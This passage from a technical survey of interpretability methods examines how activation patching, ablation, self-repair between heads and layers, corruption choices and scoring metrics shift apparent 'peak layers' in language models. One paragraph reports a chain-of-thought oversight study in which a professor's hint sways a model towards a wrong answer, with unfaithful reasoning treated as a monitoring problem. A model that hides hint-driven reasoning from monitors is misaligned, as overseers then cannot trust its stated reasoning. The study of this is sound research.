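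The researchers also measured how far the damage moved each layer's average state, and compared this shift between problems the model failed and problems it still solved. In Phi-3.5, the two groups looked nearly the same through layer 14 for most kinds of damage. They began to separate in layers 20 to 27, and the gap was largest in layers 28 to 32, at about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations for most kinds of damage. The other four models also showed the largest separation in deep layers.

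These results are compatible. A typo enters at the embeddings, so restoring an early state is much like correcting the spelling before most of the network has processed it. The late signal shows where the size of the disturbance starts to reflect failure. Neither result identifies a layer where the model's processing goes wrong. Noising would not help much either, because corrupting an early state would put the typo back.

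Labiosa and colleagues make the stronger claim that the size of the disturbance and the success of patching are negatively correlated across layers. The correlations were −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3-8B, but neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation is based on only about three to five independent points. In Llama, the disturbance grows with depth while patching becomes less effective, and any two opposite trends give a strong negative correlation. The value for Phi-3.5 is puzzling because they describe its disturbance as largest at the embeddings and in the early layers, where patching also worked best.

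For their third measure, they trained small adapters to help the models handle damaged text. Each adapter adds a few trainable weights to a group of layers. They report that adapters worked worst in the layers picked out by the other two measures. In Phi-3.5, however, adapters in layers 0–4 and 5–9, which include the patching peak, lowered accuracy by only 1.4 and 0.9 percentage points, while adapters in layers 10–14 lowered it the most, by 5.3 points.

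The length of the answers may also contribute to the early patching peak. The models wrote out their solutions over many tokens. If the patch covered only the problem text, these tokens would still attend to the corrupted activations of that text in every layer before the patch. A later patch would leave more layers corrupted, so recovery would tend to fall with depth even if the model's early layers did nothing special.

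The results for Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, partly fit this explanation. Patching the last layer rescued 26.2% of the failed problems, not much more than the 20.5% rescued by a random patch. But the best layer was 23, at 82.1%, so recovery did not fall steadily from the start. Questions with one-token answers would be a clearer test. If the clean and damaged texts had the same number of tokens and the patch covered all of them, patching would have to succeed at every layer, and the early peak would disappear.

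## How does redundancy between layers hide or spread an effect?

In the OR model, noising one head had no effect because the other had copied the same fact. A model can offer the same information at several layers for three different reasons, and each changes a layer curve in its own way:

- The skip connection, which passes the residual stream from layer to layer, carries information forward unchanged. One layer writes it, but patches also work at later layers, so the curve has a plateau.
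- Several components write the same information in an ordinary run. Removing any one of them does little damage, so single-component tests underestimate them all.
- A later component changes its output when an earlier one is damaged, which researchers call self-repair. The earlier layer then looks unimportant, and the effect may appear at the later one instead.

The original toy model has only the plateau, which runs from layer 4 to layer 6 at the final position. We compare the other two cases using the OR model, which has head A in layer 2 and head B in layer 4, and a backup model. The backup model is identical except that B writes the fact only if A's slot is empty. We remove a head by setting its output to 0, a form of ablation. The score is 0 if no copy of the fact is left.

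| Intervention on the clean run | Score with duplicate heads | Score with a backup head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A, hold B at its clean output | 1 | 0 |

Removing heads cannot distinguish the two models, but holding B at its clean output can, because B always writes the fact in the OR model and writes nothing in the backup model's clean run. If a researcher removed A from the backup model and then tested the remaining heads, the answer would seem to depend entirely on layer 4, even though layer 4 contributes nothing in a clean run.

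### Why neighbouring layer states are nearly equal

Suppose that each layer adds an update of the same size to the residual stream, that the updates have nothing in common, and that we ignore the embedding. The states after layers i and j, with i < j, then share the first i of the j updates. Their similarity under centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure, is i/j. This is 0.5 for layers 1 and 2 but 0.97 for layers 30 and 31, even though layer 31's update is entirely new.

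Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, condense such similarities into one number. With N layers, and ρ(k) for the average similarity of states k layers apart, the effective depth is

D = N / (1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/N) · ρ(k)), summed over k = 1 to N − 1

D would be 1 if all states were identical and N if they had nothing in common. Substituting the similarities i/j gives D = 2N/(N + 1), which is always below 2. For 32 layers, D is 1.94.

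The researchers measured sixteen language models on 10,000 passages of web text. Fifteen fell 20 to 44% below the reference value, and Llama-3.1-8B had an effective depth of about 1.5. They warn that this low value does not mean the model uses only one or two of its 32 layers, because plain accumulation already keeps the value below 2. They attribute most of the remaining gap to similarity between the updates of different layers. The same Llama architecture with random weights has an effective depth of about 1.1, even further below the reference, so the gap does not require training.

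The result also depends on how the researchers average the vectors in each passage. In some models the first token's vector is large enough to dominate the average. In Llama-3.1-8B it reaches roughly 310 times the typical length, and leaving it out widened the gap from 24% to 41%. Gemma-3-12B was the only model above the reference, by about 18%, but it fell below the reference when the researchers first scaled all token vectors to the same length. CKA also ignores rotations, so it would miss a layer whose only effect was to rotate every vector in the same way.

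We should therefore expect a plateau in a layer curve by default, without any task-specific explanation. But two nearly equal states can differ in the part that matters for the task. In the arithmetic study by Feucht and colleagues, only one MLP lay between the state where they could swap the starting month and the state where they could swap the answer. A similarity score averaged over general text might barely reflect such a change.

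*Ablate and Rescue* tested whether similar states are interchangeable in a model with four parallel residual streams. It set two streams to zero and then restored one of them. Streams 1 and 3 were relatively similar, but when both were set to zero, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change in the model's predictions, while restoring stream 1 undid only 67%.

### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers must process a name before a model can recall a fact about it. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". They intervened only at the tokens of the name:

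1. They found the earliest layer whose output they could copy into all later layers without changing the answer.
2. They tried to skip layers before that point by feeding the name's vectors directly into a later layer. The skipped layers received activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.
3. They repeated this from the new layer, always making the longest jump that worked, until they had a complete path.
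4. They searched again without the limit from the first step, to see whether a different path would also work.

They did this for 2,000 prompts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). The path lengths below include the embedding.

| | Average path length | Average last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, primary path | 5.91 | 4.61 |
| Llama, alternative path | 9.47 | 13.93 |
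| Qwen, primary path | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| Qwen, alternative path | 10.47 | 18.06 |

The primary paths are good evidence that recalling a fact usually takes several layers. The "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of primary paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama, where the average path skipped 0.7 layers.

Later tokens also don't always get the fact from the last layer of a path. In one test, the researchers kept only the finished state from that layer onwards and replaced the activations in all earlier layers with the other person's. Llama then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. For these prompts, later tokens apparently also needed something from the name's earlier states.

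The second search found a different path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. This search always makes the longest possible jump, so its paths tend to end in deep layers when nothing limits it. Their depth is therefore partly a product of the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the path's own latest state instead of another person's activations, the average last layer moved from 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. Path lengths changed by only about half a layer or less. The number of processing steps thus seems to be a more stable property of these models than the depth at which the steps occur.

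Hochman and colleagues say they do not know whether the models use the alternative paths in ordinary runs. Their experiment shows that other layers *can* do the computation, which is weaker than showing that several layers already do it. But their search can easily miss working paths. For about a third of prompts, combining the beginning of the primary path with the end of the alternative one still gave the right answer.

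A single layer's state can also hold more than one copy of the same information. *Refit the Probe* gives a minimal example. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe can still read y from the second. Performance collapses if later layers read the first coordinate but doesn't change if they read the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs y at this layer, because the deletion left a copy of y in place.

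The study found the same problem in models trained to track parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s) and the nesting depth of brackets. In one small model, a probe read parity with 0.987 accuracy. After the researcher deleted the probe's direction, a new probe reached 0.988. A better test is to delete one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no probe does better than chance.

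In Mamba-130M, deleting a single direction late in the network reduced parity accuracy by only 0.02%. Deleting about 255 of its 768 directions removed 89% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting as many random directions removed 1%. After the larger parity deletion, a new probe still identified parity correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so removing parity completely may reduce accuracy further.

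Patching the state at the answer position after the model's second-to-last block gave a recovery of 0.975 for parity and 0.984 for brackets. That state was therefore almost sufficient, although a single deletion of the probe's direction from it hardly affected parity.

Single-direction deletions can also put a peak at the wrong layer. In Mamba-130M, the probe for bracket nesting depth was most accurate at layer 23, where deleting its direction lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The same kind of deletion had its largest effect at layer 19, where it lowered accuracy by 46.3 points. Neither the probe curve nor the deletion curve tests where the model needs the nesting depth, though a researcher could cite the first as evidence for layer 23 and the second for layer 19.

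### Later components that compensate

The best-known case of self-repair involves GPT-2 Small and the name task described earlier, in which John gives a bag to Mary. In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified three main heads that help write the right name and eight backup heads that partly replace them. When Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

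They also ran the test in the last row of the toy table. With the main heads removed, they held the backups at their ordinary outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does sustain part of the behaviour. This loss is smaller than the 1.11 rise in the backups' contribution, perhaps because other components compensated in turn. The backups were also partly active before the main heads were removed, so this circuit combines duplicate writing with self-repair.

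*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair between whole attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The paper compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with one from another prompt and all later layers recompute.

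For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout (randomly switching off components during training), which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause.

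Compensation like this can move the peak of an ablation curve. Suppose layer 20 adds 3 to the score and later layers make up for 70% of that when it is removed, while layer 28 adds 1.5 and nothing compensates for its removal. Removing layer 20 then lowers the score by 0.9 and removing layer 28 lowers it by 1.5, so the curve peaks at layer 28 even though it contributes half as much as layer 20. Ablation is especially likely to overstate the relative importance of the last layers, because few layers remain after them to compensate.

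Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single heads in several model families. The repair varied greatly in strength between prompts and was sometimes larger than the head's original effect, so a fixed correction would not solve the problem. They traced part of the self-repair to the final rescaling step, which adjusts to the size of the remaining vector, and part to small sets of neurons.

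More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, have argued that what looks like a repair is often the release of a brake. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' activation between its ordinary value (λ = 1) and the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later component r supported the verdict:

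E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

The measurements were close to a straight line, and the fitted lines also predicted intermediate values of λ fairly well. A backup that switches on only after a failure would have given a flat line with a rise at some threshold. The slope γ_r was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components. For 52 of them it was negative, so they supported the verdict more as the neurons' signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. This count does not measure how common counterweights are in general, because they had chosen components whose weights relate to words such as "true" and "false".

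On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. This fits the result from Gong and colleagues, who removed more and more of the main heads and saw the backups' response grow gradually. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress a copied token almost stopped doing so.

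If many compensating components are counterweights, an ablation effect can correctly measure how much the output depends on a head but understate how much the head writes. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1. Removing the head lowers the score by only 2, because the counterweight no longer subtracts 1.

### Testing several layers together

If one layer can stand in for another, single-layer tests aren't enough to single out one layer, but claims about sets of layers can still be right or wrong. Denoising all of a set's outputs tests whether the set is sufficient, and noising them tests whether it is necessary. In the OR model, layers 2 and 4 are each sufficient, and neither is necessary individually, but the pair is.

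For two components, one can measure how far they replace each other by subtracting the damage from removing each one alone from the damage of removing both:

interaction = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B)

With noising, the toy models give 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for OR, 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for ADDER and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for AND. A positive value means each component can at least partly compensate for the loss of the other.

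These tests have to act on component outputs, not on whole layer states. If we patch the full state after layer 3 and again after layer 7, the later patch overwrites everything the earlier one changed, so the result is the same as patching only after layer 7.

The main obstacle to testing layers together is the number of combinations. A model with N layers has 2^N − 1 non-empty sets of layers, which is about 4.3 billion for 32 layers. At one second per test, trying them all would take 136 years. There are only 496 pairs and 4,960 sets of three, but if four layers each write the same fact, it could survive the removal of any three. Sliding windows of consecutive layers require even fewer tests, but they cannot remove layers 2 and 4 without also removing layer 3. Individual heads form far more combinations. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form about 9 million billion different sets of eleven,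 the combined size of the name circuit's main and backup groups.

A researcher who needs only one sufficient set can find it much faster. They start with all layers restored, drop one layer at a time, and put it back if the behaviour fails without it. This takes N tests, and no layer in the final set can be dropped, provided that restoring more layers never makes the result worse. Partial patches that overshoot, as in TabPFN, show that this condition can fail. The order of testing also determines which set the search finds, as with ACDC. If any 16 of 32 layers were sufficient, there would be about 601 million such sets, and calling one of them "the layers responsible" would be misleading.

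Gong and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations by starting from components they already know to be important. They measure the effect of removing each of the other 141 heads twice, once with the three main heads present and once without. Removing a backup head has a larger effect when the main heads are gone. This method requires two evaluations per head plus two shared ones, or 284 in total.

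Gong and colleagues' method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They prove that measuring single heads in the intact model cannot always identify backups, because a fully dormant backup can look exactly like a head that does nothing. The evidence for their method is weaker outside the name circuit's known backups. Across twelve tests on four mechanisms, agreement between their ranking and the measured repair averaged only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

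Removing many components at once can damage a model no matter which ones are removed, so joint tests need a comparison set of the same size and strength. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and damage, the method ranked the known backups above other heads only 40% of the time. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used a similar control in a vision model, comparing the real ablations with interventions that were equally large but unrelated to what each block had computed. The comparison showed that compensation depends on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

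Without a random control, a joint effect can look more specific than it is. In *Refit the Probe*, deleting 256 selected directions from one layer of Pythia-160M removed 92% of the model's above-chance accuracy on brackets, but deleting 256 random directions from the same layer also removed 42%.

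## How do the corruption method, the size of the patch and the score move the peak?

Much of the research on where language models store facts builds on one experiment with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, concluded from it that MLPs in the middle layers recall a fact while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising in which the researcher chooses how to corrupt the prompt, how many layers to restore at once and how to score the result. These choices affect the height of the peak, and some can move it to another layer.

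### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

A typical prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, this lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one clean vector at a time. At the last subject token, restoring layer 15 raised the probability most, by 8.7 percentage points, or 47% of the drop.

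The design partly explains why this curve peaks between the two ends. The noise usually covers several tokens, so restoring only the last one at the embeddings leaves the rest of the name corrupted. Restoring that token after the final layer has no effect. If the early layers combine information from the rest of the name into the last token, the curve will rise and then fall, even if the model looks up the fact somewhere else.

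The researchers restored component outputs to separate the effects of MLPs and attention. Restoring a single MLP had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the best window of MLPs, centred on layer 17, raised the probability by 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there raised it by at most 1.6. The best window also varied between facts. Choosing it separately for each prompt brought the average probability to 23.6%, compared with 15.0% for the best common window, although some of that difference comes from picking the maximum for each prompt.

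A further test provides better evidence for the MLPs. Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last subject token again, but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention produced no such change. The early states therefore seem to work through the MLPs that follow them. This supports a range of layers, which is also what the researchers claimed: they conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. (They went on to edit facts in these MLPs, but whether tracing predicts good layers to edit is a separate question.)

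### Noise or another subject?

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment both with noise, as before, and with the subject replaced by a different one of the same length, which made the corrupted prompt an ordinary sentence with another answer. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five MLPs at a time at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which hardly stood out when the subject was replaced instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

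One likely reason is that noise removes more information. If another landmark replaces the Space Needle, the model still has the information that the prompt is about a landmark. Noise can erase that information too, so clean MLP outputs have more to restore.

Zhang and Nanda suggest another reason: noise creates vectors that did not occur in training, which disrupts the model's ordinary mechanisms. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and the task in which John gives a bag to Mary. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Adding noise to the second "John" made these heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that steer them recovered only 49% of the logit difference, but recovered all of it when the corrupted prompt had a real name instead of noise.

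Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that noise always exaggerates a peak. When GPT-J added or subtracted numbers, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. Zhang and Nanda still recommend replacement where possible, and it is the better default because the model handles both prompts normally.

Meng and colleagues had tried other corruptions, including uniform noise and noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings. The traces looked similar, but the effects were smaller. All of these corruptions were random vectors, so the checks could not show what would happen if the subject were replaced with another real one.

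The choice of corrupted token can also change the apparent depth. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in the name task, most combinations of corruption and score missed at least two of the three heads that copy the answer, but found most of the heads that steer them. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones and measured the logit difference, they detected only heads in layers 9 to 11 of the model's 12. Testing only one of these corruptions would therefore miss some of the layers that matter.

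### Probability or logit difference?

Meng and colleagues scored their patches by probability, which does not rise in proportion to the logits. When only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from −6 to −4 adds 1.6 percentage points to the probability of the right answer, while raising it from −1 to 1 adds 46. For a single prompt, scoring by probability instead of logit difference changes the height of the peak but not its layer, because a higher logit difference always means a higher probability. When the scores are averaged over prompts, the two measures can peak at different layers.

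Suppose prompt A has a corrupted logit difference of −6 and prompt B has one of −1:

| Patched layer | Rise in logit difference, A | Rise in logit difference, B | Average rise in logit difference | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 17 points |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 31 points |

The peak is at layer 10 when measured by logit difference and at layer 20 when measured by probability. The probability score gives most of the weight to prompt B, on which the model was already close to the right answer.

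Zhang and Nanda found a comparable shift between token positions in GPT-2 XL. They restored windows of five MLPs at every position and added up the effects over all layers. When they replaced the subject, the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. The claim that recall happens at the *last* subject token depends partly on the score.

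Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the name task, the right name had a probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompt, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. As a result, probability missed one of the two heads known to suppress the right name, but the logit difference detected it. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference.

### Why a window sharpens a peak

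In GPT-2 XL, again at the last subject token, Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of layers together with adding up the effects of restoring each layer separately. Restoring them together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, as in the original study, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

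The probability score alone can cause some of this. Suppose the corrupted logit difference is −5, and restoring a layer raises it by 0.5 for each of ten middle layers and by 0.25 for each layer elsewhere. Restoring one middle layer then adds 0.43 percentage points of probability, about 2.3 times as much as restoring one of the others. Restoring all ten middle layers adds 49 points, about seven times as much as restoring ten of the others. The ratio about triples, although each layer's effect on the logit difference is unchanged.

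Zhang and Nanda often found the same inflation with logit differences, so the model's own computation must also be nonlinear. They suggest this may be because a joint patch stops corrupted information from passing through the layers inside the window, or because several layers have to work together.

Our AND model, which needs the heads in both layer 2 and layer 4, is an example of the second. If we restore the attention outputs of three neighbouring layers, only the window centred on layer 3 contains both heads, so recovery is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The curve has a perfectly sharp peak at a layer that does nothing. (In the OR model the bias runs the other way, since restoring both heads achieves no more than restoring one.)

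Windows also become shorter at the ends of the network. With the limits Meng and colleagues used, the window for the first layer contains six layers and the window for the last contains five. If all 48 layers contributed equally, the curve would still be lowest at the two ends. The shorter windows therefore favour the middle over the ends, but they can't explain a peak specifically at layer 17.

### What later tracing confirmed and changed

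The same broad pattern appears in several other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including Qwen and Dream. Dream is initialised from Qwen but fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mostly in the MLPs of early to middle layers, and a late site at the answer position, where attention dominated. Disabling the MLPs confirmed the early site.

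Attention's share of the effect varies more across models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced facts in 17 models, using noise as the corruption and probability as the score. MLPs dominated the early site in GPT and LLaMA models, but attention dominated it in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Choe, Cho and colleagues conclude that architecture can lead to fundamentally different ways of recalling facts.

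That conclusion seems too strong. When they restored a state but kept early attention corrupted, the effect in the Qwen-based models barely fell. They attribute this to the test not suppressing attention enough, and point out that switching off five layers of attention at a time did more damage than switching off MLPs. But switching off attention would also stop the last token of the subject's name from gathering information from the earlier ones. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had already proposed this explanation for a similar early attention effect in GPT-J. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also found early attention in Qwen, but only as a secondary site. Tests on single-token subjects would help, because the model doesn't have to combine several tokens into a name.

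Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, patched one layer at a time in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer sends a token to only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. They added noise to the subject and restored the layer's combined expert output at the final position. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 of 48 was best both on the facts used to choose it and on 128 new ones. In Mixtral, the chosen layer 19 fell slightly behind layer 21 on new facts (0.457 against 0.496), so the researchers describe a broad middle band. The layer 44 result doesn't contradict the early site found in other models, because the two results come from patching different tokens.

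### An equal replacement is not an equal dose

Lu and colleagues also found that one expert in layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.459 more than comparable experts did. When they scaled all the patches to the same length, the advantage fell to 0.188. They conclude that patch size does not explain the advantage, but this drop means size may explain more than half of it.

The same problem affects comparisons between layers. Replacing a vector shifts it by the difference between the clean and corrupted vectors, and the length of that difference varies with depth. Suppose the length is 2 after layer 10, where a full patch raises the score by 1, and 8 after layer 40, where a full patch raises it by 2. Layer 40 has the larger effect, but layer 10 has the larger effect per unit of length, 0.5 compared with 0.25. Full patches are right for testing whether a state is sufficient, while the effect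 per unit is better for comparing how sensitive the output is to a change at each layer.

Residual stream vectors also get longer with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports roughly exponential growth across models. At 4.5% per layer, for example, a vector would be about eight times as long after 48 layers. Each block rescales its input, so a shift of fixed length has less effect when the vector is long. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives a bound for this weakening but notes that later weights can amplify the shift again. Theory alone therefore does not determine whether a given change grows or fades.

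Experiments give no simple rule either. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), changes at about 70% of the depth altered the generated text somewhat sooner than changes at 12%, perhaps because fewer layers remained to absorb them. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), injecting a vector at late layers did not influence the output. The paper attributes this partly to the vector fading over later layers, but a vector injected early passes through even more layers.

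Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, controlled for size directly. They took multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly and rewrote them in six ways, such as adding irrelevant information. They selected 72 rewrites that made the model fail, twelve of each kind. At one of six layers, they moved the last token's vector towards its value for the original question. For each rewrite, the shift had the same absolute length at every layer, equal to half the smallest distance between the original and rewritten questions' vectors across the six layers. The score was the margin of the correct option over the best wrong one.

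| Layer (of 64) | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in margin | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.155 | 0.269 | 0.465 | 0.417 |

The effect at layer 54 was larger than at layer 52 by 0.196 (95% interval 0.143 to 0.258), and the difference was positive for all six kinds of rewriting. The effect at layer 54 was also larger than at layer 56, by 0.049 (interval 0.007 to 0.096).

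The smallest distance was always at layer 40. In a related test, moving the vector half the full distance at layer 54 raised the margin by 2.153. If the margin responds roughly in proportion to the shift, the full distance at layer 54 is more than four times that at layer 40, so ordinary patches would have moved the vector much farther at layer 54. Random shifts of the same length as in that test raised the margin by only 0.013 on average, so direction matters much more than length.

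Hu and colleagues conclude that, for the layers they tested, the result counts against a general rule that later layers are easier to patch. They say it shows where this correction works best, not where the model has a repair mechanism. The shifts were too small to produce significant differences in how many answers became correct. The researchers had also used the same benchmark to select layers 52 to 54, so this is not an independent replication.

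The rise up to layer 54 is well supported, but the drop afterwards is much less certain because its interval nearly reaches 0 and no later layer was tested. Matching the lengths also doesn't control for the choice of position, so the values at early layers could be low because the information reaches the last token only in later layers.

### Small gaps and clipped scores

For one prompt, the gap between the clean and corrupted scores is the same at every layer, so dividing by it cannot move the peak. Averaging recovery over prompts can, because a tiny gap magnifies a small change. Take three prompts:

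| Prompt | Gap | Rise at layer 10 | Recovery at layer 10 | Rise at layer 25 | Recovery at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |

Average recovery is 0.5 at layer 10 and 1.5 at layer 25, so one small change in prompt C puts the peak at layer 25. Clipping each recovery to between 0 and 1 gives an average of 0.5 for both layers. Dividing the total rise by the total gap gives 0.75 for layer 10 and 0.27 for layer 25, which moves the peak to layer 10. Two sets of prompts with different typical gaps could therefore have peaks at different layers even if the model processes them in the same way.

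*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) handles near-zero gaps by clipping recovery values to the 5th and 95th percentiles. This reduces the influence of extreme cases, but the limits depend on how many prompts have small gaps.

For arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues used a measure that divides the rise in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. When the corrupted prompt contains other numbers, that probability is usually tiny. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as a tenfold gain, although the model still almost never gives the right answer. Zhang and Nanda attribute the measure's extremely pronounced peak with replaced numbers to this small denominator.

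Clipping negative recovery values to 0 can bias the average upward. If the true effect is 0 and noise makes the measured recovery −0.4 or 0.4 equally often, the clipped values average 0.2. Clipping also hides differences between patches that all reach the upper limit.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, discuss these faults in their own results. They told a model that a professor endorsed a wrong answer, then patched in activations from a run without the hint. They compared clipped recovery between cases where the hint had changed the answer and controls where it had not. They scanned six layers and 24 token positions and found sites with higher recovery in the changed cases. But when they patched the selected sites together, and when they tested such sites on held-out cases, recovery was higher in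 the controls.

This could happen even if the patch had the same effect on both groups. Suppose it raises the margin by 1 everywhere, and the gap is 10 in a changed case and 0.5 in a control. Recovery is then 0.1 in the changed case and 2, clipped to 1, in the control, so the difference is −0.9.

Li and colleagues set recovery to 0 when the gap was below 0.000001, but a gap of 0.001 would pass that filter, and dividing by it would multiply any effect by 1,000. They also note that gaps can have different signs. If the hint raises the correct answer's margin, a patch that raises it further gets a negative recovery, which clipping turns into 0. They therefore warn that the negative contrasts do not show a weaker mechanism in the changed cases. Their tests failed to isolate a compact mechanism, but one may still exist. Reporting the gaps and the unclipped change in margin for each group would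 make the comparison easier to interpret.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every component takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates each effect by multiplying the clean–corrupted difference by the gradient of the score. This is exact only if the score changes linearly as the patch is applied. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to nonlinear responses in later layers, not to the patched component itself. For the five most important components, the average error was 42 to 69% of the range of true effects on factual recall, and 7 to 44% on other tasks. In Pythia-410M, the paper's warning score for unreliable estimates was highest in layers 11 to 15, which contain the circuit for the name task, so attribution patching may distort a layer curve in the layers that matter. In GPT-2, attribution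 patching ranked a layer-4 head 27th instead of 7th. A correction for curvature, calculated in five steps along the patch, cut the error from 18% to 3% on GPT-2's name task, but only from 53% to 49% on Llama-3.1-8B's factual recall. Gradient estimates are useful for choosing which components to examine, but a claim about the peak layer should rest on actual patches.

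## Can the test data create a difference in depth between two tasks?

Two collections of text require a model to predict different tokens, in different proportions, and this can produce a difference in depth that has nothing to do with the task. Researchers often compare tasks by damaging the same layers while a model works on two kinds of text. If the early layers matter more for one task, they conclude that those layers specialise in it, but the difference may come from the tokens being predicted. Comparisons of recovery scores or peak layers can have the same problem.

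### From damage to specialisation

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) switched off one layer at a time in several versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off certain layers, such as layer 23 in Qwen, reduced accuracy on maths problems by 60 to 80%. On trivia questions, the largest drop was only 10 to 30%. The paper concluded that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers.

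Answer length could explain part of this contrast. Suppose that, on any task, removing layer A causes a fatal error at 1% of tokens and removing layer B causes one at 0.1%. In a 200-token maths solution, removing A would spoil 87% of answers and removing B 18%, so A would look critical. In a three-token trivia answer, removing A would spoil 3% and removing B 0.3%, so neither would look critical. Nepal and colleagues may still be right, but the contrast between the two benchmarks is weak evidence for their conclusion.

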